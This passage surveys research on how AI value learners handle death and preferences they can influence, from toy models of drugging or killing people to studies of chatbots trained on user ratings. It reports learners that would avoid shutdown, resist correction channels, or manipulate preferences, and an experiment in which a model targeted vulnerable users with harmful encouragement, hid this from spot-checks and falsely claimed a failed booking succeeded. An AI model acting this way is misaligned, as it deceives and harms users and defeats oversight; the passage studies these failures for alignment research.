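The error comes from the learner's model of how people choose. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip containing more total reward, with some random noise. But people also consider where a clip ends and how much reward is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, a learner with unlimited data ends up treating expected future reward as if it were the reward itself. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. Something similar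 happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to fetching a key. An agent trained on human comparisons climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The proof that a small error of this kind leads to the worst possible result covers only the three-state world. But Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best outcomes are rare and a state that merely leads to them is easy to stay in. Survival meets both conditions. A cancer patient may choose one gruelling treatment after another in order to dance at a daughter's wedding, which happens once, while being alive can continue every day. A learner that gives each day of life a reward of its own would approve of every treatment, and might then advise against the wedding because the journey is risky. If the error were strong enough, it would rank the patient in Nagel's coma above one who lived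 well and died sooner. Marklund and colleagues do not discuss this case, although they show that the same confusion could give a machine a reason to avoid its own shutdown.

Their closest human example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to delay a ritual such as handwashing, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. If the system learned that the first short delays earn reward, it could collect that reward indefinitely by leaving patients uncured.

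In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible repair in which the learner assumes that people score a clip by the rewards inside it plus the value of the point where it ends, and estimates both from their choices. This models people better, but applying it to survival requires choices that separate survival from its usual benefits. The most informative would be a choice between death and a life with nothing left to live for. People sometimes make that choice in advance, by refusing life support in case they fall into a permanent coma, but very few ever face it directly.

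### The price of a small risk

People do trade small chances of death against other things, and economists use those trades to put a number on life. *Life and Death Choices*, a chapter of a textbook on welfare economics, gives the rule. If c is the most that someone would pay to reduce their chance of dying by ε, the value of their life is c/ε. For someone who would pay up to $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000,

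$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10,000,000

A figure of $10 million per death prevented makes sense for decisions about crash barriers. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they spend $10 million and prevent one death on average.

But hardly any of them would accept $10 million to die. The chapter prices a life in two other ways and gets absurdly different results. A person who hands a robber the $1,000 in their pocket values their life at $1,000 or more. If the same person would die so that their family could have $10 billion, they value it at $10 billion or less.

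A little algebra explains why the payment for a small risk doesn't settle the matter. Let L be the utility the person would lose by dying, and m the utility of one more dollar to them now. If $1,000 is the most they would pay, then

L / 10,000 = 1,000 × m, so L = 10,000,000 × m

The learner has inferred how L compares with the value of a dollar at the person's present income, but not how much they would value their ten-millionth dollar, which is probably much less than their next one. If the utility of money levels off below L, no sum could make up for death, yet the person would still pay exactly $1,000 for the small reduction in risk.

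In the textbook's model, the utility of money is its square root, and being dead subtracts a fixed amount, K. For someone with $25,000 to spend and a K of 3,162, the small-risk method values a life at about $1 million, but that person would need about $11 million paid to their heirs to be indifferent to certain death. For someone with $100,000 and the same K, the small-risk figure doubles to about $2 million. A learner that treated these dollar figures as utilities would conclude that death was twice as bad for the richer person, though in the model it is equally bad for both.

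The philosopher John Broome showed in 1978 that these prices can reverse a decision. In the textbook's version, a government plans a project that costs $20 million, brings benefits of $50 million and will probably kill five workers. At $1 million per life, it comes out $25 million ahead. If the government knew which five workers would die and had to pay each of them $11 million, the project would come out $25 million behind, even though only the knowledge of who would die had changed.

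Adding up utilities instead of dollars removes the inconsistency, but the results may still be hard to accept. The chapter imagines 100 people with $25,000 each, one of whom will die. A policy would give each of them another $15,000 and cause one more death. Total utility rises from 12,649 to 13,676, whether or not anyone knows who the victim will be. A learner that maximises total utility would therefore adopt the policy.

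No sum of money would persuade most people to die, but L can't be infinite for them, because they still accept small risks of death, such as crossing the road for a coffee. If a designer made L infinite, any plan with any chance of death would have an expected utility of minus infinity. The learner could never let the person ski, which the chapter treats as a risk of about one in a million per day. It couldn't recommend staying at home either, because people die there too, and it couldn't rank two plans that both carried some risk.

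Large gambles are also hard to interpret. A post on Econlib (2018) considers an even chance of living forever or dying at once, and its author suspects that almost nobody would take it. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and the rest of an ordinary life has a utility of 1, a person who maximises expected utility and refuses the gamble must rate eternity below 2. But people who refuse may instead weigh a large chance of death differently from a small one. One commenter, aged 25, would accept the gamble if it could not be put off, while another would wait until 90, or perhaps 85.

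### How steady the wish to live is

These calculations assume that a person has a single attitude to death that a learner can measure. The best evidence on whether that attitude is stable comes from people close to dying. *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) reports on 168 cancer patients in palliative care who marked their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. The median change was under 10 millimetres, whether the marks were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But the largest change for each patient averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days. A learner would usually find a stable wish if it asked every day, but it might catch a patient at an unusual moment if it asked only once.

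Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being predicted the ratings best, and their importance changed as death approached. Only 29 percent of the patients admitted were well enough to take part and agreed to, so the participants were the fitter patients.

A later analysis, reported in Psychiatric News, grouped the patients by how their will to live changed over time. It stayed high in 58 percent, moderate in 11 percent and low in 3 percent. Another 18 percent lost it during their stay and 10 percent gained it. Those who gained it had arrived with the worst nausea, and the researchers suggested that treating nausea might help patients recover the wish to live. In such a case, the learner should not record a low mark on the line as a preference for death. The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients* describes a separate study of 189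 patients, in which hopelessness, loss of dignity and the sense of being a burden were also associated with a weaker will to live, though medicine may be less able to relieve these.

A suicidal crisis is a clearer case of a wish that often passes. Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people whom others had stopped from ending their lives. Decades later, about 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed follow-up studies of people who had received hospital care after harming themselves, not all of whom had meant to die. After more than nine years, about 7 percent had died by suicide. That is far above the rate for other people, so these people needed continuing help. Survival alone also doesn't prove that someone is glad to be alive. But a learner that treated a wish to die during the crisis as a settled preference would have been wrong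 about most of them.

Not every wish to die is a passing crisis. Oregon's assisted-dying law, in force since 1997, originally required a terminally ill adult to ask twice, at least 15 days apart, and once more in writing, and two doctors had to confirm that the person was able to decide. About nine in ten of those who have died under the law were concerned about losing their independence or the activities they enjoyed, and fewer than a third about pain. In Williams's terms, many of them had lost the things that gave them a reason to go on. Yet about a third of the people whose requests doctors approved never used the option. Some died of their illness first, and others may have wanted the choice more than the death. Even a considered request can coexist with a wish to live, as *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance* points out in discussing palliative patients who say they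 want to die and also ask for treatment to cure them.

People who are not facing death vary in how long they want to live. *To Live or Die* (Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) collects several surveys. About a quarter of 715 university students in four European countries wanted to reach 100, as did about a quarter of 1,631 young and middle-aged adults in the United States and about a third of older people in two Finnish studies. Among close relatives of centenarians, 56.5 percent did, though many attached conditions, such as not being bedridden. Armstrong's imaginary person, who sets a limit at a hundred, is therefore quite ordinary.

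Araújo and colleagues asked 121 Portuguese centenarians whether they wanted to live longer. Thirty-one percent did, 31 percent did not, and 38 percent took no clear position. Those who wanted more time often had a particular event in mind, such as a grandson's graduation or the arrival of spring. Those who didn't want more time spoke of boredom, uselessness and loneliness. Most of those who took no clear position said the matter was in God's hands. This answer may express a firm view that neither the person nor a machine should decide, but a system learning human values could mistake it for missing data.

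Nobody had asked these centenarians at thirty, so the study can't show how many had changed their minds. It does show that centenarians differ, and that a learner that applied the majority view of young people to them would be wrong about the 31 percent who wanted to live longer.

### After a death

A learner that acts for more than one person also needs a rule for counting people who have died. The simplest rule is to count only the living. But if the learner marks an outcome down for frustrated wishes, it can improve its score by killing the most dissatisfied people, and it would get a perfect score if everyone were dead, because the dead have no frustrated wishes.

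In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes a learner that builds a model of each person and uses it to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. He warns that if the learner leaves the dead out of its calculation, it may choose actions that kill people who give low ratings. To prevent this, he includes the dead with a score of 0.

Whether that is enough depends on how the learner combines the ratings. For example, three neighbours might rate their futures at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The third plays the drums all night, and the other two would each rate their futures at 1 if the drummer died.

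| How the learner scores the street | Drummer alive | Drummer dead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the living | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average of all three, the dead at 0 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Average of square roots, the dead at 0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lowest rating among the living | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Lowest rating of all three, the dead at 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Keeping the drummer on the list shrinks the gain from the death, but a plain average still rises. Hibbard prefers a curved scale, such as the square root, on which a gain to someone badly off counts for more than the same gain to someone well off. That protects the drummer from two neighbours, but it would not from a hundred who each rose from 0.9 to 1, because their small gains would add up to more than the drummer's loss.

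Scoring by the lowest rating has a different defect. If the dead are rated 0, the learner has a strong incentive to keep everyone alive. But after the first death from any cause, the score stays at 0 whatever the learner does, so it no longer has an incentive to help anyone.

Since death is scored as 0 and ratings can't go below 0, no life can count as worse than death. If a patient has asked for months to be allowed to die, death still can't score higher than continued life, however low they rate each further day. Economists do put other outcomes on the same scale as death, and *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) does this for risks of severe lifelong disability. The designer could let ratings go below 0, but then a learner that underestimated someone's wish to live would again get a higher score if that person died. A fixed zero also gives no weight to wishes about what happens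 after death, such as who should look after the children, because a dead person's score is the same in every future.

A learner might also replace people with new ones who are easier to please. Hibbard prevents this by scoring outcomes only for people who are alive when the learner makes its plan, using the values they have at that time. Using those values also stops the learner from altering people so that they give higher ratings. But if the group of people and their recorded values never changed, later generations would live under the preferences of the dead, which Hibbard thinks we would regard as a catastrophe. He therefore has the learner update both periodically, and suggests that the people already in the group decide who joins it.

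Philosophers have looked for a principle that would rule out replacement altogether. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, examines Peter Singer's attempt. Singer held for many years that killing someone is wrong mainly because it frustrates their wish to live. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why a new person's wishes could not make up for the frustrated one. Singer answered that a new wish is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Having plenty of water is no reason to make yourself thirsty, and creating a satisfied person likewise adds nothing that could offset a death. McMahan objects that no life could then be better than neutral, since satisfying a wish would only bring a person back to where they started, and it would be best never to create anyone. Singer avoided this by also counting happiness as good in itself, but if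 happiness can outweigh frustrated wishes, enough happy newcomers can outweigh one person's wish to live.

Another approach is to count only people who will exist whatever the learner does. A replacement then adds nothing to the score, but a new life of pure misery also subtracts nothing, so the learner has no reason to avoid creating one. *Life and Death Choices* adds an example from Broome. A million dollars can save either a newborn or a 20-year-old woman, and whoever is saved will live to 80. If the newborn dies, the parents will have another child, who will also live to 80. If the learner counts everyone's years, saving the woman gives about 160 and saving the newborn gives 100. If it leaves out the second child, who exists in only one of the two futures, saving the woman gives about 80 and saving the newborn still gives 100, so the learner lets the woman die. According to the chapter,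 many people will probably reject that result.

If we add up everyone's years, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can score higher than a small, happy one. Taking the average avoids this problem, but the average can rise when there are fewer unhappy people.

McMahan concludes that no plausible form of utilitarianism protects people from replacement, and adds a constraint against killing anyone who has done nothing to make themselves liable to it. The constraint isn't absolute, but he thinks it would hold in every case likely to arise. A learner with such a constraint alongside its utility function would refuse to kill the drummer however many neighbours complained. The designer would still have to specify which actions count as killing. People already disagree about whether stopping treatment at a patient's request does. The designer would also have to decide whether the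 learner kills the person in Armstrong's example if it books the first meeting with Professor Long, knowing that the person will then choose to die at a hundred.

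## Learners that can change the preferences they learn

A learner that books the first meeting with Professor Long helps to determine whether the person wants to die at a hundred, as well as finding out. This is influenceable learning, in which the learner's actions can change what it will conclude about the person's values. If the learner earns its score by satisfying whatever preferences it ends up attributing to the person, it has a reason to steer towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a craving for a drug.

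### The heroin model

Armstrong built a small model to show how this could happen. The learner can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they are the learner's evidence about what the person wants. At first the learner doesn't know that the person will desperately seek more heroin if it forces the drug on them, and will make moderate efforts to avoid heroin if it doesn't.

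It considers 25 utility functions. In five of them, the person's attitude to heroin is fixed. For example, if they mildly dislike it, forcing it on them scores −1 and refraining scores 1, and if they strongly dislike it, the scores are −2 and 2. In the other twenty, the person's attitude depends on what the learner does. One of these describes someone who strongly wants heroin if the learner has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing then scores 2 and refraining scores 1, because each action satisfies the preference it leaves the person with.

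The designer gives the learner sensible starting beliefs: a 45 percent chance that the person mildly dislikes heroin, a 45 percent chance that they strongly dislike it, and 10 percent for everything else. Even if that last 10 percent all went to the function most favourable to heroin, the scores would be

forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

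so the ignorant learner leaves the person alone.

Now suppose the learner studies people until it knows exactly how they react in both cases. It models people as rational and always acting on their preferences. Only one of the 25 functions then fits what it knows, the one on which the person strongly wants heroin if forced to take it and mildly avoids it if not. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the learner forces the drug on the person.

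The learner is right about how people behave, but the human model wrongly treats the craving as a preference the person had all along, when the injection created it. A better model would include the fact that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they wanted before. The craving would then be no evidence of what the person preferred before the injection, and the learner would have only the undrugged person's mild avoidance as evidence. Mild dislike would have a probability of at least 82 percent, forcing heroin on the person would score about −0.45 at best, and refraining would score 1.

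When a learner has the wrong model of people, predicting their reactions better makes its choices worse. The ignorant learner behaved well because it relied on the designer's hint that heroin is bad, and exact knowledge of people's reactions overrode that hint. More observation can't correct the model, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards implies that any behaviour will fit some utility function if people are assumed to be rational.

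Other researchers had suggested to Armstrong that a learner has no motive to manipulate preferences if it treats them as facts fixed before it acts. The heroin learner does treat them this way, so according to its own model it is only satisfying a conditional preference that the person always had, and is manipulating nobody.

A reader objected that heroin turns the person into someone with a different utility function. Most people would agree, but "the drug changed what they want" and "they always wanted it on condition of having had it" predict the same behaviour. Sometimes the second description is better. Suppose the learner gives someone a sock and they go looking for another, although they would have turned down socks if it had left them alone. The reactions and the scores are the same as for heroin, but nobody would mind. Another reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its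 own withdrawal symptoms. The first dose has no benefit, but every later dose is worth taking. A learner that measures benefit by how strongly someone wants something would give them the first dose to create a need it could then meet.

### Dewey's value learner

The rule that many of these arguments start from comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. The learner does not start with one utility function. It has a set of candidates and a rule for how likely each is to be the right one, given everything the learner has done and observed. It scores an action a by

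score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, including future ones that might follow from a. For each history, the learner works out how likely that history is, which utility functions it would then consider correct, and how good the history is according to them.

The example of a delivery drone shows why the learner should judge its plans by the beliefs it will have later. The drone has a sandwich to deliver and is equally unsure whether its owner is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the drone rates its plans by its current beliefs, going to either address is worth 0.5 and asking first lowers that to 0.4, so it guesses. Under Dewey's rule, the drone takes into account that it will know the right address once it has asked, so it values asking at 0.9 and asks.

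The designer fixes the rule P(U | h) at the start, and the learner can't edit it. This is the defence against a problem with judging plans by future utility functions, which seems to give the learner a reason to adopt whichever one is easiest to satisfy. Because the rule is fixed, the inner sum is a single number for each history, so the learner is maximising one ordinary utility function over histories, and P(U | h) already determines everything it will ever count as learning about values. If that rule counts whatever the person says as evidence of their values, a history in which the learner pressures them into saying something convenient scores as high as one in which they say it freely.

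### Cake or death

Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!* shows how such a rule can fail. A learner assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that it should value giving people cake, and that it should value giving them death. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to value. It can also ask its programmer which is right without losing any value, and the answer will settle the question.

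| How the learner judges its plans | Ask first | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, undecided beliefs | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the beliefs it will have, with the answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the beliefs it will have, knowing the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the learner doesn't ask, it produces three deaths, each worth 0.5 to it, for a total of 1.5. In the first row, it evaluates each possible answer using its current values, so a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it gets without asking, so it doesn't ask. In the second row, it uses the values it would have after hearing the answer, so the cake is worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and the three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is "death". The average is 2, so it asks.

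The third row is more troubling. The learner has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its rule changes its values only when it hears the answer. If it doesn't ask, it can keep treating death as half right, so it kills three people.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected correctness. For every action and every candidate utility function, the probability that the function is correct must be the same on average after the action as before it. Bayesian reasoning about facts already works this way, since nobody can plan an experiment that they expect to raise their confidence in a particular result. Armstrong's post defined a "world" only by what actually happens, and a reader pointed out that the third case disappears if a world also includes what the programmer would say if asked. A learner that knows the answer then knows which world it is in and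 gains nothing by keeping quiet. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) later set out when certain types of agents have a reason to steer their own learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, turned these ideas into two definitions. A learning process is unriggable if no course of action changes, on average, the reward function the learner ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the reward function, so the learner can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

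In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask first. A banker's rewards are easy to get and worth 10, while a doctor's are worth 1.

If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whoever they ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the outcome, rather than any fact about the world.

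Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which an agent has a reason to manipulate its learning process even though the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

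A riggable learner may even choose an action that loses reward whichever preferences are right. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would bring only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is the worse choice by the standards of both careers. An unriggable learner that maximises its expected score never accepts a certain loss like this.

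The paper also tests the example on a small grid, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother's opinion counts as the correct one. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking them. It stays undecided, walks straight to the banker's money and counts a reward of 4.9, though its true reward is −0.1. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, it asks the father because he is nearer. It then expects a reward of 5.2, but its true reward averages 2.45.

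### Fixing the question in advance

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general fix, which they explain using the example of an envelope. If people tell a learner to maximise the reward they wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the learner can't influence what the envelope contains. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the learner can write its own message. The designers can avoid this problem by telling it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the learner on. It can still write a message, but that message would be no evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid experiment, a learner with this kind of rule aims for whatever the mother would say if asked. When both parents would say "doctor", it goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

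Making a learning process unriggable also makes it less flexible. If people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to work out a great deal rigorously beforehand, down to the definitions of "asking" and "parent". A designer who finds out after a year that the human model is wrong will want to correct it, but the learner could try to control any channel for corrections.

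An uninfluenceable learner would still force the drug on the person in the heroin model. Facts about how people react determine the conditional utility function, and the learner only discovers those facts, so it meets the definition of uninfluenceable. An envelope rule could prevent this by requiring the learner to satisfy the preferences the person would show if it never drugged them. But the same rule applied to socks would stop the learner from giving anyone their first sock. To write a better rule, the designer would already have to know which changes in people are acceptable.

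### Whose moment counts

The envelope rule gives authority to the person nobody has influenced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether any such choice can be right in general. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with states, actions, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and one reward function. Their dynamic version has a reward function for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's ratings, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. Any event can therefore get several ratings, including ratings from states the person was not in when it happened.

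In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his ordinary state, Bob rates each step at which it leaves him alone at 10 and each step at which it shows him a theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates further theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his ordinary state. Suppose that it adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, over H steps:

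always influence: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

never influence: 10H

Over two steps, influence earns 0 and restraint earns 20. Over three, influence earns 100 and restraint 30, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead converts Bob and keeps him converted. The paper proves a more general result for cases with two cognitive states where the change can't be undone. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

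Planning over a shorter horizon removes that incentive but leaves others. Clickbait gets attention immediately but makes readers lose trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This is partly why YouTube explored longer planning.

Carroll and colleagues object to the argument that the system should convert Bob because, if the ratings are right, he really will be better off. They say this assumes that a life's value is the sum of its moments and that Bob's ratings before and after his conversion use the same scale. Bob also couldn't protect himself by rating conversion at −10,000, because the believer could then inflate his own ratings, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

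They also give a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, just as the heroin learner's rule could not separate heroin from socks.

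### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. We can test these rules on a person whom the learner could drug into contentment, using Bob's numbers for the ratings. When sober, the person rates a day without the drug at 10 and a dose at −100. When drugged, they rate a day without the drug at −100 and a dose at 100. The effect wears off if the learner stops giving the drug.

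| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the learner does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Drugs them if it plans for three days or more | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Drugs them, even in a one-day plan | Ignores what they wanted beforehand |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves a sober person alone, but keeps a drugged one drugged | Locks in the preferences it starts with |
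| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the learner | Leaves a sober person alone | Can't aim at better preferences, and still permits bad influence elsewhere |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the learner must not alter how they develop | Leaves a sober person alone | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later | Leaves a sober person alone, but gives a drugged one another dose | Misses delayed harm and makes the learner less capable |
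| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the designer declares correct | Never drugs them if the designer picks the sober state, always does if the drugged one | The designer has to know which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Leaves them alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

The paper introduces ParetoUD, which permits a plan only if, in every state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those plans, the learner picks one that it can't improve by the person's preferences in one state without making it worse by their preferences in another. The person's sober preferences can therefore rule out the drug, but Diana's tired preferences can also rule out the nudge, so she stays on the couch.

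Under the initial-reward rule, a learner gains nothing by changing later ratings, because it never consults them, but it locks in the preferences it finds first. If the learner first met the person when they were drugged, it would keep them drugged, and if they sobered up, it would drug them again over their objections. Learning their preferences afresh every month wouldn't necessarily help, because a person kept in that state would ask each time to stay in it. A less extreme case is a therapy chatbot that learns at the first session what a patient approves of. If the patient approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if the patient would later have questioned them.

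The same rule can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition urges him to become one. He comes to hate the life, but the system keeps urging him on because it counts only his earlier opinion.

Carroll and colleagues find that, across their examples, all eight rules either permit influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be of much use. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, but a single bad case is enough to show that a rule is not safe everywhere. Ignorance does not cause the difficulty, because the analysis assumes that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, which is more than a real learner would know.

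In this model, a person can rate what the system does but can't directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another. This limitation matters a good deal in the heroin case, because "I don't want to become someone who wants heroin" is a judgement about such a change, called a meta-preference. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of this kind. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends with changing preferences in ways most of us find acceptable, without any theory of which moment's preferences should count.

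### Training on people's approval

Chatbot developers already choose among these rules, usually without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard method of training on human comparisons to the final-reward rule. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where this could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy conversations, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence liked encouragement, and the model learned to give it within a few rounds. In another task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed out of the user's sight, and it learned to say that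 the booking had gone through.

A third task resembles the heroin model. Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic because it assumes that everyone enjoys the harmful act.

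They dropped a similar assumption in the therapy task and let only some users reward bad advice. Even when these users were just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their messages, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave everyone else proper advice. Someone who spot-checked its conversations would have seen almost nothing wrong. The models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often barely changed.

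The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by remarking on the weather at their destination. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce if some people reward bad advice, but does not measure how many people do.

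A milder version affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

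A benchmark from the same year, ELEPHANT, measured how far 11 models protect a user's self-image. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the models did so 45 percentage points more than humans on average, and in 48 percent of moral conflicts they sided with whichever party the user claimed to be. It is less clear whether training on approval causes this. The 2026 paper attributes part of the disagreement on that question to a common measure, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model may change its answer because the objection moves it a long way or because it was never sure, and the later stages of training mostly alter how sure it is.

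Ratings from real users are also mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share of positive ratings was above average for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was also above average where beliefs had apparently been distorted, but well below average where value judgements or actions apparently had been. Perhaps people are more likely to notice and resent having acted against their own values than having come to believe something false. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

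The broadest comparison so far weakens the claim that people teach models to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices between chatbot answers and separated deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. In one set, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the others, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this was harmless, because people often preferred agreement when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the results differed between sets. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured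 the less agreeable one. The same method can therefore lead a learner to infer different preferences depending on whom it asks and how.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect when a model knew something about its user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points. A profile also gives a model the kind of cue that let the model in the therapy experiment pick out its 2 percent. But each test was a single reply, which can show that a model endorses what someone already thinks but can't show that it would first change their mind and then get their approval.

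## Turning conflicting wishes into one utility function

People's wishes conflict even when the learner has not influenced them. Someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred might also want to be alive next year, and someone who presses a pleasure lever all day might pay a neighbour in the evening to lock the room. A learner that acts on a utility function has to turn such wishes into one set of numbers. Beginning in 2018, Armstrong developed one of the most detailed proposals for doing this.

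Armstrong doesn't think people have utility functions. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argues that without a utility function, what a person comes to want depends on the order in which they face choices. He also expects people who could edit their own minds to become more consistent, as some investment bankers already have by training themselves to maximise expected money. He would rather start with an acceptable utility function than let preferences drift into a bad one. In *resolving human values completely and adequately*, he sets a modest standard for the result. It must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong wish must have a strong influence on it unless the person's other wishes conflict strongly with that wish.

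### From thoughts to weights

Armstrong starts from the situations people imagine. Someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines going with a friend, imagines going alone, and judges the first to be better. He calls this a partial preference, because it compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores the rest of the world. Behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, so he defines these inner judgements as the raw material of a person's values, and he admits that this is a normative assumption. This definition gives a simple account of lying, in which a person says one thing while picturing another.

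To read such judgements, a learner would have to know what the patterns in a brain stand for. Armstrong would test each guess about a pattern's meaning by checking what it predicts. If a researcher thinks that a pattern means hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the guess is wrong. Armstrong considers working out these meanings the more important half of the project and expects much of that work to come from neuroscience.

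A person thinks about very little at any moment, so the learner also has to ask questions. Armstrong limits it to short hypothetical ones, such as whether someone would have wanted sushi if they had walked past a restaurant. In *A theory of human values* he discards any preference that people would form only in unusual conditions, because drugs or brain surgery could make them endorse almost anything, but he keeps what people say in ordinary conditions about unusual ones. The learner would therefore ignore a request for heroin that follows a forced injection, and count what the same person said beforehand about becoming a user. The rule helps less with someone who has lived beside the lever for years, because the craving is now part of their ordinary condition.

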